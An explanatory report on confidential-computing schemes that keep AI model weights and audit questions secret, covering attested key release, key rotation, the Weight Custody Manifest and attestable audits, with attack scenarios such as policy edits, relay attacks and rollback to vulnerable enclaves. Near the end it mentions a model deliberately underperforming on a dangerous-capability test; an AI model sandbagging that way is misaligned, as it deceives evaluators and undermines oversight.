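A second AWS example checks only a hash called PCR1, which covers the enclave's kernel and startup code. Any application built on the same kernel and startup code would pass, including one that prints the key. An auditor therefore has to know both whether the policy requires a hash and what that hash covers.

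Nitro Enclaves have no access to GPUs, so a large model cannot run in one. AWS now supports similar conditions on key release for whole virtual machines, through a security module called NitroTPM.

The KMS holds K and will use it for anyone the policy allows, so anyone who can edit the policy can give themselves permission to decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. Without attacking the enclave or the cipher, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, adds their own account to the policy and asks the KMS to decrypt.

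A subtler attacker could leave the attestation requirement in place and add the measurement of a malicious enclave. This would look like an ordinary software update in the log.

On AWS, "grants" add permissions to a key without changing its policy. Someone who checks only the policy, even with a complete list of who can edit it, could miss a grant that lets another account use the key to decrypt.

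NVIDIA's design gives the policy to a separate "key-release authority", which by default has no control over the servers. This prevents a server administrator from approving their own software. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not stop.

A developer can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve each policy edit, raising an alarm whenever one occurs, and denying policy editors access to the encrypted files. For risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the KMS and possibly keeping it offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Anthropic is also exploring having other parties check the code and run independent key servers. An outside auditor's key server could then refuse software that the developer had approved.

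A regulator counting the people with access to a model should include anyone who can edit the key release policy or issue grants, as well as anyone who can read the weights. If five engineers can read the weights and twenty administrators can edit the policy or issue grants, the total is up to 25.

### Keeping the key inside the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5, RAND's security levels for withstanding state attackers, effectively require the key management service (KMS) to run inside the enclave. Outside administrators then can't edit the policy for releasing the key K, and attackers can't steal a copy of it from a machine outside the enclave.

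The key is hard to keep because some enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine have no lasting storage of their own and can't regenerate the same secret after a restart. The developer can leave such an enclave running permanently and keep the key in its encrypted memory, but a power failure destroys the key. Sealing the key to the chip would let it survive a restart, but it would still be lost if the processor broke.

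A developer could let several enclaves hold K, so that the key would survive as long as one of them kept running. Cohere already does this similarly with the keys that protect its customers' traffic. A virtual machine shares them only with others that have passed attestation, according to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*.

The enclaves also need a rule for software updates. An administrator can add the new version's measurement to a list if the KMS is outside the enclaves. If the KMS is inside, the old version has to release K to the new one, so the developer must write the rule for when it does so in advance, as under SGX's exact-program policy.

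A last weakness is that if the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, unencrypted copies of the weights existed there before the enclave received them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two options. The developer can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights after encrypting them, or it can train the model in an enclave too. Only training in an enclave would keep the weights from their owner throughout, and the design does not cover it.

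### Rotating the keys of a 2 TB model

Suppose a developer has encrypted the 2 TB model with data key D₁ and wrapped D₁ with wrapping key K₁.

AES-GCM, the usual cipher for this purpose, cannot encrypt the model in one piece. It numbers each 16-byte block of a message with a 32-bit counter and reserves two of the values, so a message can contain at most

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes ≈ 68.7 GB

If a chunk were larger than 68.7 GB, the counter would repeat and the cipher would reuse the same stream of secret bits. The developer therefore has to split 2,000 GB of weights into at least 30 chunks (2,000 ÷ 68.7 ≈ 29.1). In practice it would probably use much smaller chunks, because an enclave should check that a chunk is intact before using any of it, and holding 68.7 GB in memory to do so is awkward.

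Each chunk also needs its own *nonce*, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. A developer can easily break this rule by numbering the chunks from zero, fine-tuning the model, and then encrypting the new version with the same key and numbers. Anyone who has both encrypted files can then combine them to cancel out the encryption and get the bitwise difference between the two sets of weights. Using a new data key for each version prevents this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that reusing keys is more dangerous for weights than for most data because the files are so large.

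**Replacing the wrapping key** is quick because the KMS re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, D₁, and the 2 TB file does not change. The KMS decrypts D₁ with K₁ and encrypts it with a new key, K₂. Once no server needs the copy of D₁ encrypted with K₁, the developer deletes that copy and destroys K₁. This does not help if D₁ itself has leaked, because D₁ still decrypts the file.

**Replacing the data key** requires an enclave to decrypt all 2 TB with D₁ and re-encrypt them with D₂, which takes about 33 minutes at 1 GB per second. The developer also has to replace every other copy of the file. Sending one to a customer over a 1-gigabit-per-second line takes about four and a half hours. Running enclaves keep D₁ until they restart.

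A thief's copy does not change when the developer re-encrypts its own, so what rotation achieves depends on what the thief already has.

| The thief already has | Replacing the wrapping key | Replacing the data key |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrapping key | Works, if the developer deletes every old wrapped key before the thief gets one | Does not help by itself if the old wrapping key stays in use |
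| Only the data key | No effect | Works, if the developer deletes every old file before the thief gets one |
| Only the encrypted weights | Little effect, since D₁ stays in use | Helps only if the developer also destroys every copy of D₁ |
| The encrypted weights and the data key | No effect | No effect |

The last row matters most for AI governance. A leaked password becomes worthless once its owner changes it, but stolen weights keep working, and the developer cannot change them without training a different model. Rotating the key therefore limits future thefts but cannot undo one that has already succeeded.

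### Approving new software

Every change to the enclave's software produces a new measurement, and someone has to vouch for that measurement before adding it to the policy. Reading the source code is not enough, because the running program might not match it. An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program can insert a back door without changing the source code.

A *reproducible build* solves this. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same measurement. The developer publishes both the source and the compiled program, and the service provider or an auditor compiles the source independently and compares the result with the published program. If the two match, it doesn't matter who compiled the copy that runs.

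Making the build reproducible takes care because it has several stages. A compiler turns the source into a program, another tool packs the program into a container, and a third turns the container into an enclave image. A timestamp at any stage is enough to change the final hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs, which also leaves less code for others to review. If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can accept a program from a third party they all trust.

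Cohere describes the most open process among the large developers' services. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, its code is open source and reproducible, and it publishes the approved measurements as signed releases. A public log records the signatures, so the company could not quietly approve a special version for one customer. This documentation goes slightly further than Cohere's statement when the service launched in September 2026, when it told Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that it still planned to publish the full serving software.

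Reproducible builds cover only software whose source is available. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware makers and cloud platforms is closed-source. Attestation can prove that this firmware is genuine and has a particular version number, but outsiders cannot check what it does.

Anthropic's loader has a different gap. It runs any accelerator program that the company's build server has signed, after several engineers have reviewed the code. These programs can change without changing the loader's measurement, which is practical, but an outside auditor who approves the loader also has to trust the build server and its signing key.

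### Retiring old software

Removing a measurement from the release policy matters as much as adding one. Suppose version 7 of the loader has a bug that lets an attacker run their own code in the enclave. The developer fixes the bug in version 8 and moves all its servers to that version, but leaves version 7's measurement in the policy.

An attacker who controls a server can still obtain the old image, version 7, which was never secret, and start it on genuine hardware. The attestation is accurate, so the KMS finds the measurement on its list and releases the data key, which the attacker then uses the bug to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The patch doesn't prevent it because the attacker chooses which version to run.

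For an ordinary update, the developer adds version 8, moves the servers to it, and then removes version 7. For a serious flaw, it should remove version 7 first and accept that some servers cannot restart until they have the new version. In both cases it must also shut down any enclave that still runs version 7, because that enclave already has the key.

Operators have a reason to delay, since a new version may fail and they may want the old one back. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises them to preserve the values needed for a rollback when they update the enclave's software. That is sensible when the update adds a feature, but after a security fix they should keep those values outside the active policy. Otherwise, an attacker could also roll back to the vulnerable version.

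Besides the loader, NVIDIA's table lists changes to track in firmware, drivers, the GPU software, the model file and the KMS itself. Cohere's service measures the model along with the software, so even a new model needs a new approved measurement, as Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* explains. This gives customers more information than a general-purpose loader would, but the list of approved measurements changes more often and has more old entries to remove.

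### Stolen files and future computers

A thief who steals only encrypted weights can keep them in case the KMS later leaks the key or a large quantum computer breaks the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this strategy by its common name, "harvest now, decrypt later".

Quantum computers threaten today's public-key encryption far more than they threaten AES with a 256-bit key. The encrypted file is therefore less exposed than the reply in which the KMS encrypts the data key, D, with the enclave's public key. An operator who recorded that reply, and any encrypted connection around it, could break the encryption years later, recover D and open the stored file. The developer should move this exchange to quantum-resistant methods first. Attestation signatures are less urgent because a forged one is useful only while a KMS still accepts it.

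The American standards agency NIST published quantum-resistant standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and organisations were still adopting them in December 2026. Both rely on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so an advance in solving those problems could weaken both. The 2024 standards also include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that relies on hash functions instead.

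If the thief has to wait ten years, a model that is at the frontier today may also have little commercial value, because anyone will be able to download a better one by then. Medical records or trade secrets in users' prompts may stay sensitive for much longer.

### What developers offer in 2026

Most of the confidential inference on offer protects users' data, and its documentation says much less about weights.

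| Developer | Status in late 2026 | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Launched in September, listed as beta | Prompts and responses |
| OpenAI | Testing with a small group of customers since November | Prompts and responses |
| Anthropic | Published research design; separate storage scheme for business customers | Weights and user data in the design; stored user data in the scheme |
| Google | In production | User data |
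| SpaceXAI and Deepgram | Deployments on customers' premises | Weights and user data |

Cohere's service reverses the roles in the weight-release design. The enclave sends attestation evidence to the customer, whose own software checks it and then encrypts the prompt with a public key that the enclave generated. Cohere's stated goal is that neither it nor the cloud provider can read prompts or responses. The weights are in the same protected memory while the model runs, which should hide them from the cloud provider too. But Cohere lists keys for memory and customer traffic, and none for decrypting the weights that is released only after attestation.

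OpenAI's Private Inference has a similar purpose. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system processes prompts and responses in attested environments and that OpenAI has given no date for general release.

The evidence for Google is more limited. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Google, Apple and Meta as companies that already run such systems. Google Cloud also offers a toolkit that lets other developers' applications encrypt prompts for an attested server.

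Hiding prompts from the developer makes it harder to detect misuse. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI announced an alternative the same day. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key the customer controls.

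Anthropic followed in September with a scheme that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. Automated monitoring sends alerts directly to the customer. Giving the customer the storage key does not bind it to an enclave, since the customer can decrypt the data anywhere.

An enclave could enforce monitoring as well as privacy. Anthropic's post on confidential inference suggests that the loader might run a request only if a safety classifier, a program that screens for misuse, has signed it. It also suggests limiting how much data can leave a server that holds unencrypted weights, which would slow down a thief who got inside.

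Enclaves do not make a service trustworthy by themselves, so customers still have to check the whole path their data take. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in enclaves. The disconnection does not show whether an enclave failed or a secret leaked elsewhere along the route.

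Products that protect weights are for customers who want to run a developer's model on machines they control. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture describes sending these customers a fully encrypted model and releasing the key after attestation, so that the developer cannot see the prompts and the customer cannot see the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names two examples: SpaceXAI's models on Dell systems with Blackwell GPUs, and Deepgram's speech models, which use key management from the security company Fortanix. These are a supplier's short descriptions of its customers, with no details of who can edit the release policies. Some of the supporting software is also unfinished; NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists Red Hat's support for confidential GPUs as a technology preview.

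## Weight Custody Manifest: model weights on a customer's machines

Some customers will run a frontier model only on machines they own, where a contract can forbid copying the weights but cannot prevent it. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for this situation. It builds on attested key release by adding a signed file that states the release conditions and by setting an expiry date on the server's permission to use the key.

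OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the idea. OPAQUE (2026) announced version 3.0 of its confidential-computing platform in June. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the main explanation of the manifest. OPAQUE also expects to contribute three of its other specifications to that foundation, according to a press release carried by Webull.

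*Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought the company in October. The specification's author now belongs to a developer with its own closed weights to protect. *IA et informatique confidentielle* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to use the technology to secure AI agents' workflows. Anthropic's plans for the manifest are unclear.

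### A release policy with two signatures

The manifest identifies the encrypted weights, lists the measurements of the serving software that may decrypt them, and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. The *builder*, who made the model, and the *custodian*, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest.

The manifest lists both the model and the software in one file, so an auditor can see which combination the parties approved. The measurement of a general-purpose loader does not show this. The manifest can also link to a signature in the Open Source Security Foundation's format for AI models, which helps show who published the weights but not whether a particular server may currently open them.

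The broker's operator has to fix in advance which manifest the broker accepts, and the broker must ignore any policy that arrives with a request. This is because valid signatures alone do not give a manifest authority. A customer could generate two signing keys, call one "builder" and the other "custodian", and sign a manifest that approves a program for copying the weights, and both signatures would pass the check.

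This gives the broker's operator final control over the key. The two signatures prevent the builder or the custodian from pretending that the other agreed to a change, but a dishonest custodian with access to the key can ignore the manifest altogether. A customer acting as custodian would control the key it is not supposed to have. If the developer is the custodian, the second signature adds little. An independent custodian would be a check on the developer's changes, but the developer would have to trust another company with its model.

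Running the broker in its own enclave would reduce the need for that trust. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a design, also meant for developers who license a model to a customer. Attestation can then show which code applies the policy, though someone still has to approve that code and any change to it.

### From the challenge to the key

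Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Siddique describe the same attested key release, which takes place each time the serving program starts. The broker first issues a *challenge*, a value that it will accept only once. The processor then signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key called the transport key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies evidence for the same launch. The broker checks the signatures and the measurement, and confirms that the challenge is fresh and that nobody has revoked the credentials. It then encrypts the model key with the transport key and sends back the encrypted key.

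The transport key prevents a relay attack, which a customer who owns the network can easily attempt. Suppose the customer runs the approved program on server A and a modified program on server B. Server B requests a challenge and passes it to A, which produces a genuine, fresh attestation. Server B then forwards that attestation to the broker as its own.

B receives a message that only A can decrypt. If the broker had sent the key unprotected to whichever machine delivered the evidence, B would have it. B also cannot put its own public key into the attestation, because any change would invalidate the processor's signature.

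The exchange establishes which program receives the key, but that program might still release the key or the weights. Siddique points out that attesting an application does not remove an approved export function from it. A reviewer would have to check the program for ordinary features that write weights to disk, such as saving a copy of the model after fine-tuning.

The broker also cannot recognise a forged attestation if somebody has extracted the attestation key from a chip. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and points to the published research on physical attacks.

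### Identifying the right program

A broker can approve a program only if the attestation identifies that program, and on many customers' systems the attestation does not. Companies often run their software with Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs, packaged in containers, over a group of machines. Confidential AI's version of Kubernetes usually places an entire machine, or node, inside one enclave. The attestation covers what the node loads at launch, but Kubernetes starts the containers later.

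Two different programs on the same node therefore produce the same launch measurement. If the broker checked only that measurement, a customer could start its own container next to the approved one and request the model key. The attestation would show genuine hardware and approved software, so the broker would release the key.

The attestation has a field for extra data that could identify the container, but someone has to fill it in truthfully. The Kubernetes control plane, which decides what runs where, normally confirms each program's identity. Confidential AI treats the control plane as hostile because the customer runs it, so the identity has to come from software inside the enclave.

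Confidential AI's release rule also covers a program's startup arguments. If the approved program starts with different arguments, it gets the encrypted weights but no key. This is a sensible precaution because a single argument might turn on a debugging mode or change where the program writes its files.

### Renewing a 24-hour permission

Under WCM, the serving program must renew its permission to keep a key released to its enclave, on a schedule the parties configure. If it misses a deadline, it must stop serving and wipe the key, even if the enclave is still running. Some proposals for licensing AI chips apply the same idea to the hardware.

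Suppose a permission lasts 24 hours and the program requests a new one every six hours. The program renews its permission at noon on Monday, and the developer revokes the customer's access one minute later. The broker refuses the next request at 18:00, but the existing permission remains valid until noon on Tuesday. The customer can therefore keep using the model for 23 hours and 59 minutes after the revocation.

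If the developer had revoked access just before noon, the last renewal would have been at 06:00, and the permission would have run out 18 hours after the revocation. A customer whose access is revoked therefore keeps the model for 18 to 24 hours, or 21 on average. A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second could produce 864 million tokens in 24 hours, which the customer might use to train an imitation of the model.

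The developer could write the program to stop as soon as the broker refuses a renewal, which would reduce the average to three hours. But the customer controls the network and can discard the refusal before it arrives, so if the customer is uncooperative, the developer can rely only on the permission expiring.

The program cannot distinguish a blocked message from a broker failure, so an honest customer gets the same grace period during an outage. If the broker fails, every server keeps running for at least 18 hours, and all stop within 24. If renewals are spread evenly over time, a 20-hour outage would stop a third of the servers. Once the broker is back, the stopped servers must attest again. Any that have also cleared the weights from memory must reload them, which could add half an hour for a large model.

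| Permission lasts | Program renews every | Longest use after revocation | Outage that every server survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |

Renewing the permission more often makes the service more robust without extending the longest time a permission can outlast a revocation. Shortening the permission makes revocation take effect sooner but requires a more reliable broker. With a one-hour permission, the developer would probably want several brokers in different places, and each one is another target for a thief.

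### Clocks and erased keys

These figures hold only if the program can measure 24 hours. A virtual machine often gets the time from the host or from a server on the network, and here the customer controls both. If the customer runs the clock at half speed, the permission lasts 48 hours, and if the customer stops the clock, the permission never expires.

A customer may also be able to extend their access by pausing the enclave. If they expect to lose access, they could renew the permission on ten servers, pause them all, and resume them one at a time after the revocation. If the servers' clocks stop during the pause, this gives the customer up to ten days of use. A clock that jumps ahead by a day instead harms an honest customer, because it makes the program wipe its key.

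Siddique leaves deployment teams to find a suitable time source. The program needs only the time elapsed since its last renewal, not the calendar date, so a processor counter that the host cannot alter would be enough. AMD offers one called Secure TSC on SEV-SNP. A developer could also grant a number of tokens instead of hours. The enclave would count them in its protected memory and need no clock, but a customer could save tokens and use them after a revocation.

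Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been wiped from memory. Python may have copied the key several times, and deleting a variable does not overwrite the copies. Wiping the key also does not stop the model, because the unencrypted weights are already in memory and the program can use them without the key. To stop the model, a developer has to make sure the software also clears the weights, or at least refuses to run them.

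Expiry can also help retire vulnerable software. If the broker checks the measurement again at each renewal, a developer can withdraw an old version, and servers that still run it lose their permission within a day. But the serving program enforces its own deadline, so an attacker who has already exploited the vulnerability can copy the key or the weights and ignore the deadline.

### What OPAQUE tested

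OPAQUE's public example runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the company's software kit. Both signatures on the manifest passed verification. The broker released the placeholder for the approved measurement but not for a changed one, reporting that the changed measurement was not on the accepted list.

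That shows the code makes the right decision in those two cases. No enclave ran, and the example omits the encrypted delivery of the key, so it does not test the defence against relayed evidence.

The conformance suite is broader, with 91 cases in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). The cases cover manifest signatures, the release decision, the program's handling of the key after release, and the lineage of models derived from the original. Lineage matters because a customer who fine-tunes a model creates a new file that the original manifest does not identify.

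OPAQUE's kit passes all 91 cases in the suite. But the suite uses synthetic root certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones, and it does not check GPU evidence cryptographically. A developer whose policy requires a GPU therefore cannot tell from a perfect score whether the broker would detect a forged GPU report. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE wrote both the code and the specification, so a misunderstanding could easily affect the tests too.

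The evidence from real hardware comes from OPAQUE itself. Pogorelec reports that the company ran the exchange with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This suggests that the protocol can work with genuine attestations from all three manufacturers. It is unclear whether any run combined processor and GPU evidence in one release decision, as a large model would require. A successful run in a reputable cloud is also weak evidence of how the protocol would perform on a machine whose owner is trying to break into it.

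OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. This does not rule out a mistake in the source code, which would appear in both builds.

### NVIDIA's division of control

NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models on self-hosted machines addresses the same problem, mainly by separating the parties' powers. NVIDIA assigns them as follows.

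| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the enclave image, release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Who may use the model, what data go in, what the service retains | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | Host machines, firmware, network, storage | Unencrypted weights, their keys or the enclave's memory |
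| Key-release authority | Expected measurements, verifier, KMS | Control of the host or the virtual machine, by default |

The model provider and the key-release authority correspond roughly to WCM's builder and custodian. The main difference is that NVIDIA's key-release authority keeps the agreement in the configuration of the verifier and the KMS, whereas WCM puts it in a signed file that accompanies the model and that any compatible broker could read. NVIDIA's threat model also includes no expiry for a released key.

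When the hardware is on the customer's premises, the customer is often also the platform operator. NVIDIA trusts the operator to keep the service available but not to see the weights, and it treats physical attacks and side channels as out of scope. The strict separation in the table therefore holds only if the operator does not tamper with the hardware.

The customer also takes a risk, because it runs the model provider's image next to its own confidential records. NVIDIA lists a malicious image as another threat the design does not stop, and suggests that the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, with a source review or an outside audit where the stakes are high.

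The customer's best protection is its control over the network, since it can block the image from sending prompts to the developer. A renewal scheme like WCM's complicates this because the enclave must regularly exchange encrypted messages with the broker, and the customer cannot read them. The customer could limit the size of these messages. An attestation takes up only kilobytes, so a tight limit would leave little room for stolen records.

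Both designs require the parties to cooperate on updates. In NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider builds the image and disables interactive administrator access, and any emergency access needs separate approval. But the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software control other measured parts, including the runtime policy. If the operator applies an urgent patch to one of these, the attestation may change, and the KMS may not release the key until someone approves the new values. The parties would benefit from agreeing beforehand on a deadline for that approval.

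### Adoption

No developer appears to have shipped a model under the manifest yet. The specification is still a developer preview, and Siddique writes that an open format needs independent implementations. TRACE, another specification that OPAQUE backs, has more support. The Linux Foundation took it on with the backing of AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others. But TRACE standardises evidence about running AI workloads, not the release of keys.

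Closed models already run on customers' premises without the manifest. SpaceXAI's models run on Dell systems, for example, but outsiders cannot tell how much control SpaceXAI keeps after delivery.

Some customers may resist a permission that expires. Pogorelec notes that part of the demand comes from sovereign clouds, which keep systems within a country's legal borders. A government may want such a cloud to avoid depending on a foreign company, but a 24-hour permission would let that company switch off the model within a day. A custodian in the government's own country could run the broker instead. That would protect the government from a sudden cut-off, but the government could also order the custodian to keep renewing the permission or to hand over the key.

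## Attestable Audits: single-use keys for testing a confidential model

An outside auditor may need a model for only a few hours, so an enclave can create a key for a single test and then discard it, whereas a customer who runs a model for months needs a key that survives restarts.

In an audit, the developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, even by accident, the test loses its value. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. An auditor who uses the developer's ordinary interface sends the questions in plain text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially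 poorly.

The public has only the two parties' word that they ran the stated test on the stated model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that protects both secrets and also produces a public proof.

### From two secrets to one signed score

The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the questions. An enclave then starts from a public software image, and the audit runs as follows.

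1. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and publishes an attestation that contains the public one.
2. The developer checks the attestation, uses the public key to set up a secret key k₁ with the enclave, and sends the weights encrypted with k₁.
3. The auditor makes the same checks, sets up a different secret key k₂, and sends the audit code and questions encrypted with k₂.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the audit in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops either party's code from tampering with the rest of the enclave.
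5. The audit code outputs a single overall result, R, and the enclave obtains a second attestation that covers it.
6. The enclave publishes R and the second attestation in a public log, then shuts down.

The second attestation is, in simplified form,

A = Sign(a, [m, H(W), H(T), R])

where a is the attestation key, m is the enclave's measurement, H is a hash function, W is the weights and T is the audit code with its questions. A reader of the log learns neither W nor T. But if two models have entries with the same H(T), the reader knows that both took the same test.

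The paper's pseudocode leaves R out of the signing step, although the text describes the attestation as binding R. An implementer has to include R, or someone could publish a better score next to a genuine signature.

Allowing only one result also limits how much of the model malicious audit code could steal. If R is a 64-bit number, the code can leak at most 64 bits through R in each audit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits, so copying it would take 500 million audits. An audit that returned the model's full answers could leak much more each time.

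The protocol also lets users check that they are talking to the audited model. A new enclave downloads the audit record, receives the weights from the developer, and shuts down if their hash does not match the record. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the prompt, the hash of the weights and R.

Single-use keys are much less convenient at this stage. Schnabl and colleagues start a fresh enclave for every user session, so nothing from one user's prompts remains for the next user. Each enclave has a new key, so the developer must deliver the weights again. That took up to two minutes for their small model, and would take about half an hour for a 2 TB model at 1 GB per second. A busy service would probably need longer-lived enclaves or a KMS.

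### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Because these enclaves cannot use a GPU and have limited memory, the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They compared the enclave with ordinary CPUs and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

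| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which AWS reserves for the host. The lack of a GPU slowed the model far more. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 500 summaries of 38 tokens, the median length, would take nearly three hours, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU.

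Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure matches the four-core processor without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. They expect an implementation with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The developer may audit a compressed model but deploy the larger original, so the audit results may not hold for the deployed model. The protocol therefore has an optional first stage in which an enclave compresses the weights and signs the hashes of both versions. This proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that they behave alike. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the GPU version, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

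A genuine signature is also of little use if the test is weak. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that proves a particular safety filter checked an AI agent's response. The proof worked, but one of the filters they tried caught only 54% of unsafe content. An attested audit has the same weakness, because a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities will get a correctly signed low score.

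### Nothing to rotate or recover

The private key exists only in the enclave's memory and disappears when the enclave shuts down, so nobody has to rotate it or back it up. Unlike a key under RAND's irrecoverable key policy, it can be lost without serious harm, because the developer still has the weights and the auditor still has the questions.

Each party also decides for itself, before every audit, whether to trust the enclave's measurement, so there is no standing release policy for an administrator to edit. If the software has a known flaw, either party can stop the audit by withholding its secret.

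The prototype uses elliptic-curve cryptography, so a future quantum computer could decrypt recorded uploads even after the key is deleted. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real system could use quantum-resistant methods instead.

If the enclave crashes, the audit has to start over. The new enclave generates new keys, and both parties check its attestation and upload everything again. Saving progress to disk would require a key that survives the crash, which would bring back the rollback problems of sealing. Dividing a long audit into shorter ones, each with its own signed result, would limit the work lost in a crash.

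Restarts could also let a dishonest operator improve a score. The operator controls the power and the network, so it could block a disappointing result before it reached the log, claim that the machine had crashed, and run the test again. MMLU accuracy varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three processor set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation to random sampling, so a few more attempts might raise the score by a few points. The auditor would notice having to upload the questions again, but the public wouldn't know about the rerun unless the auditor disclosed it.

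If both parties refuse to upload anything until the attestation from step 1 appears in the log, every abandoned audit will leave an entry without a result, though someone would still have to ask why the result is missing.

### Certifying a property instead of a hash

After the enclave shuts down, the signed record is the only public evidence of the audit. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, examines how to reuse such records and when they stop being valid.

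When a program is secret, outsiders cannot inspect it or work out its expected hash themselves, so an ordinary attestation tells them little. *Property-based attestation* instead proves that the program has some property, such as having passed a security scan. Imamura's version combines two certificates, each signed inside an enclave:

- A build certificate links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program.
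- An audit certificate links the same source hash to the results of the audit.

A customer checks that the running program's measurement matches the build certificate, and that both certificates contain the same source hash and build settings. The customer then knows that the program came from the audited code, without seeing that code.

An open-source server hashes the model weights it loads and includes the hash in its attestation, so the weights need no build certificate. The audit certificate links this hash to a benchmark score, for example on resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input).

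This design protects the developer's secrets more than the auditor's. The developer runs the audit, and the audit software and its settings are open to inspection, so a benchmark with hidden questions needs a protocol closer to that of Schnabl and colleagues. Imamura's prototype is also much smaller. It runs a security scanner called Bandit on a Python script, rather than testing a model, inside an SGX enclave and produces the audit certificate.

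Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable results. The suggested answer is for customers to specify which audits they require. That prevents a developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer could still repeat the required one or try it on several versions of a model. A public log of every attempt would help with both problems.

A certificate can also become invalid long after the audit. If researchers find a serious flaw in an enclave platform, the manufacturer revokes the affected version, and certificates from that version no longer pass verification. Someone then has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine. Because the keys are single-use, both parties must upload their secrets again, so the developer must keep the old weights and the auditor the old questions for as long as anyone relies on the score.

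### Who should host the machine

Imamura argues that a third party with no reason to cheat either side should host the audit, because a host with physical access may be able to extract the attestation key. A developer who hosts the audit might forge a good score, while another host might steal the developer's secrets.

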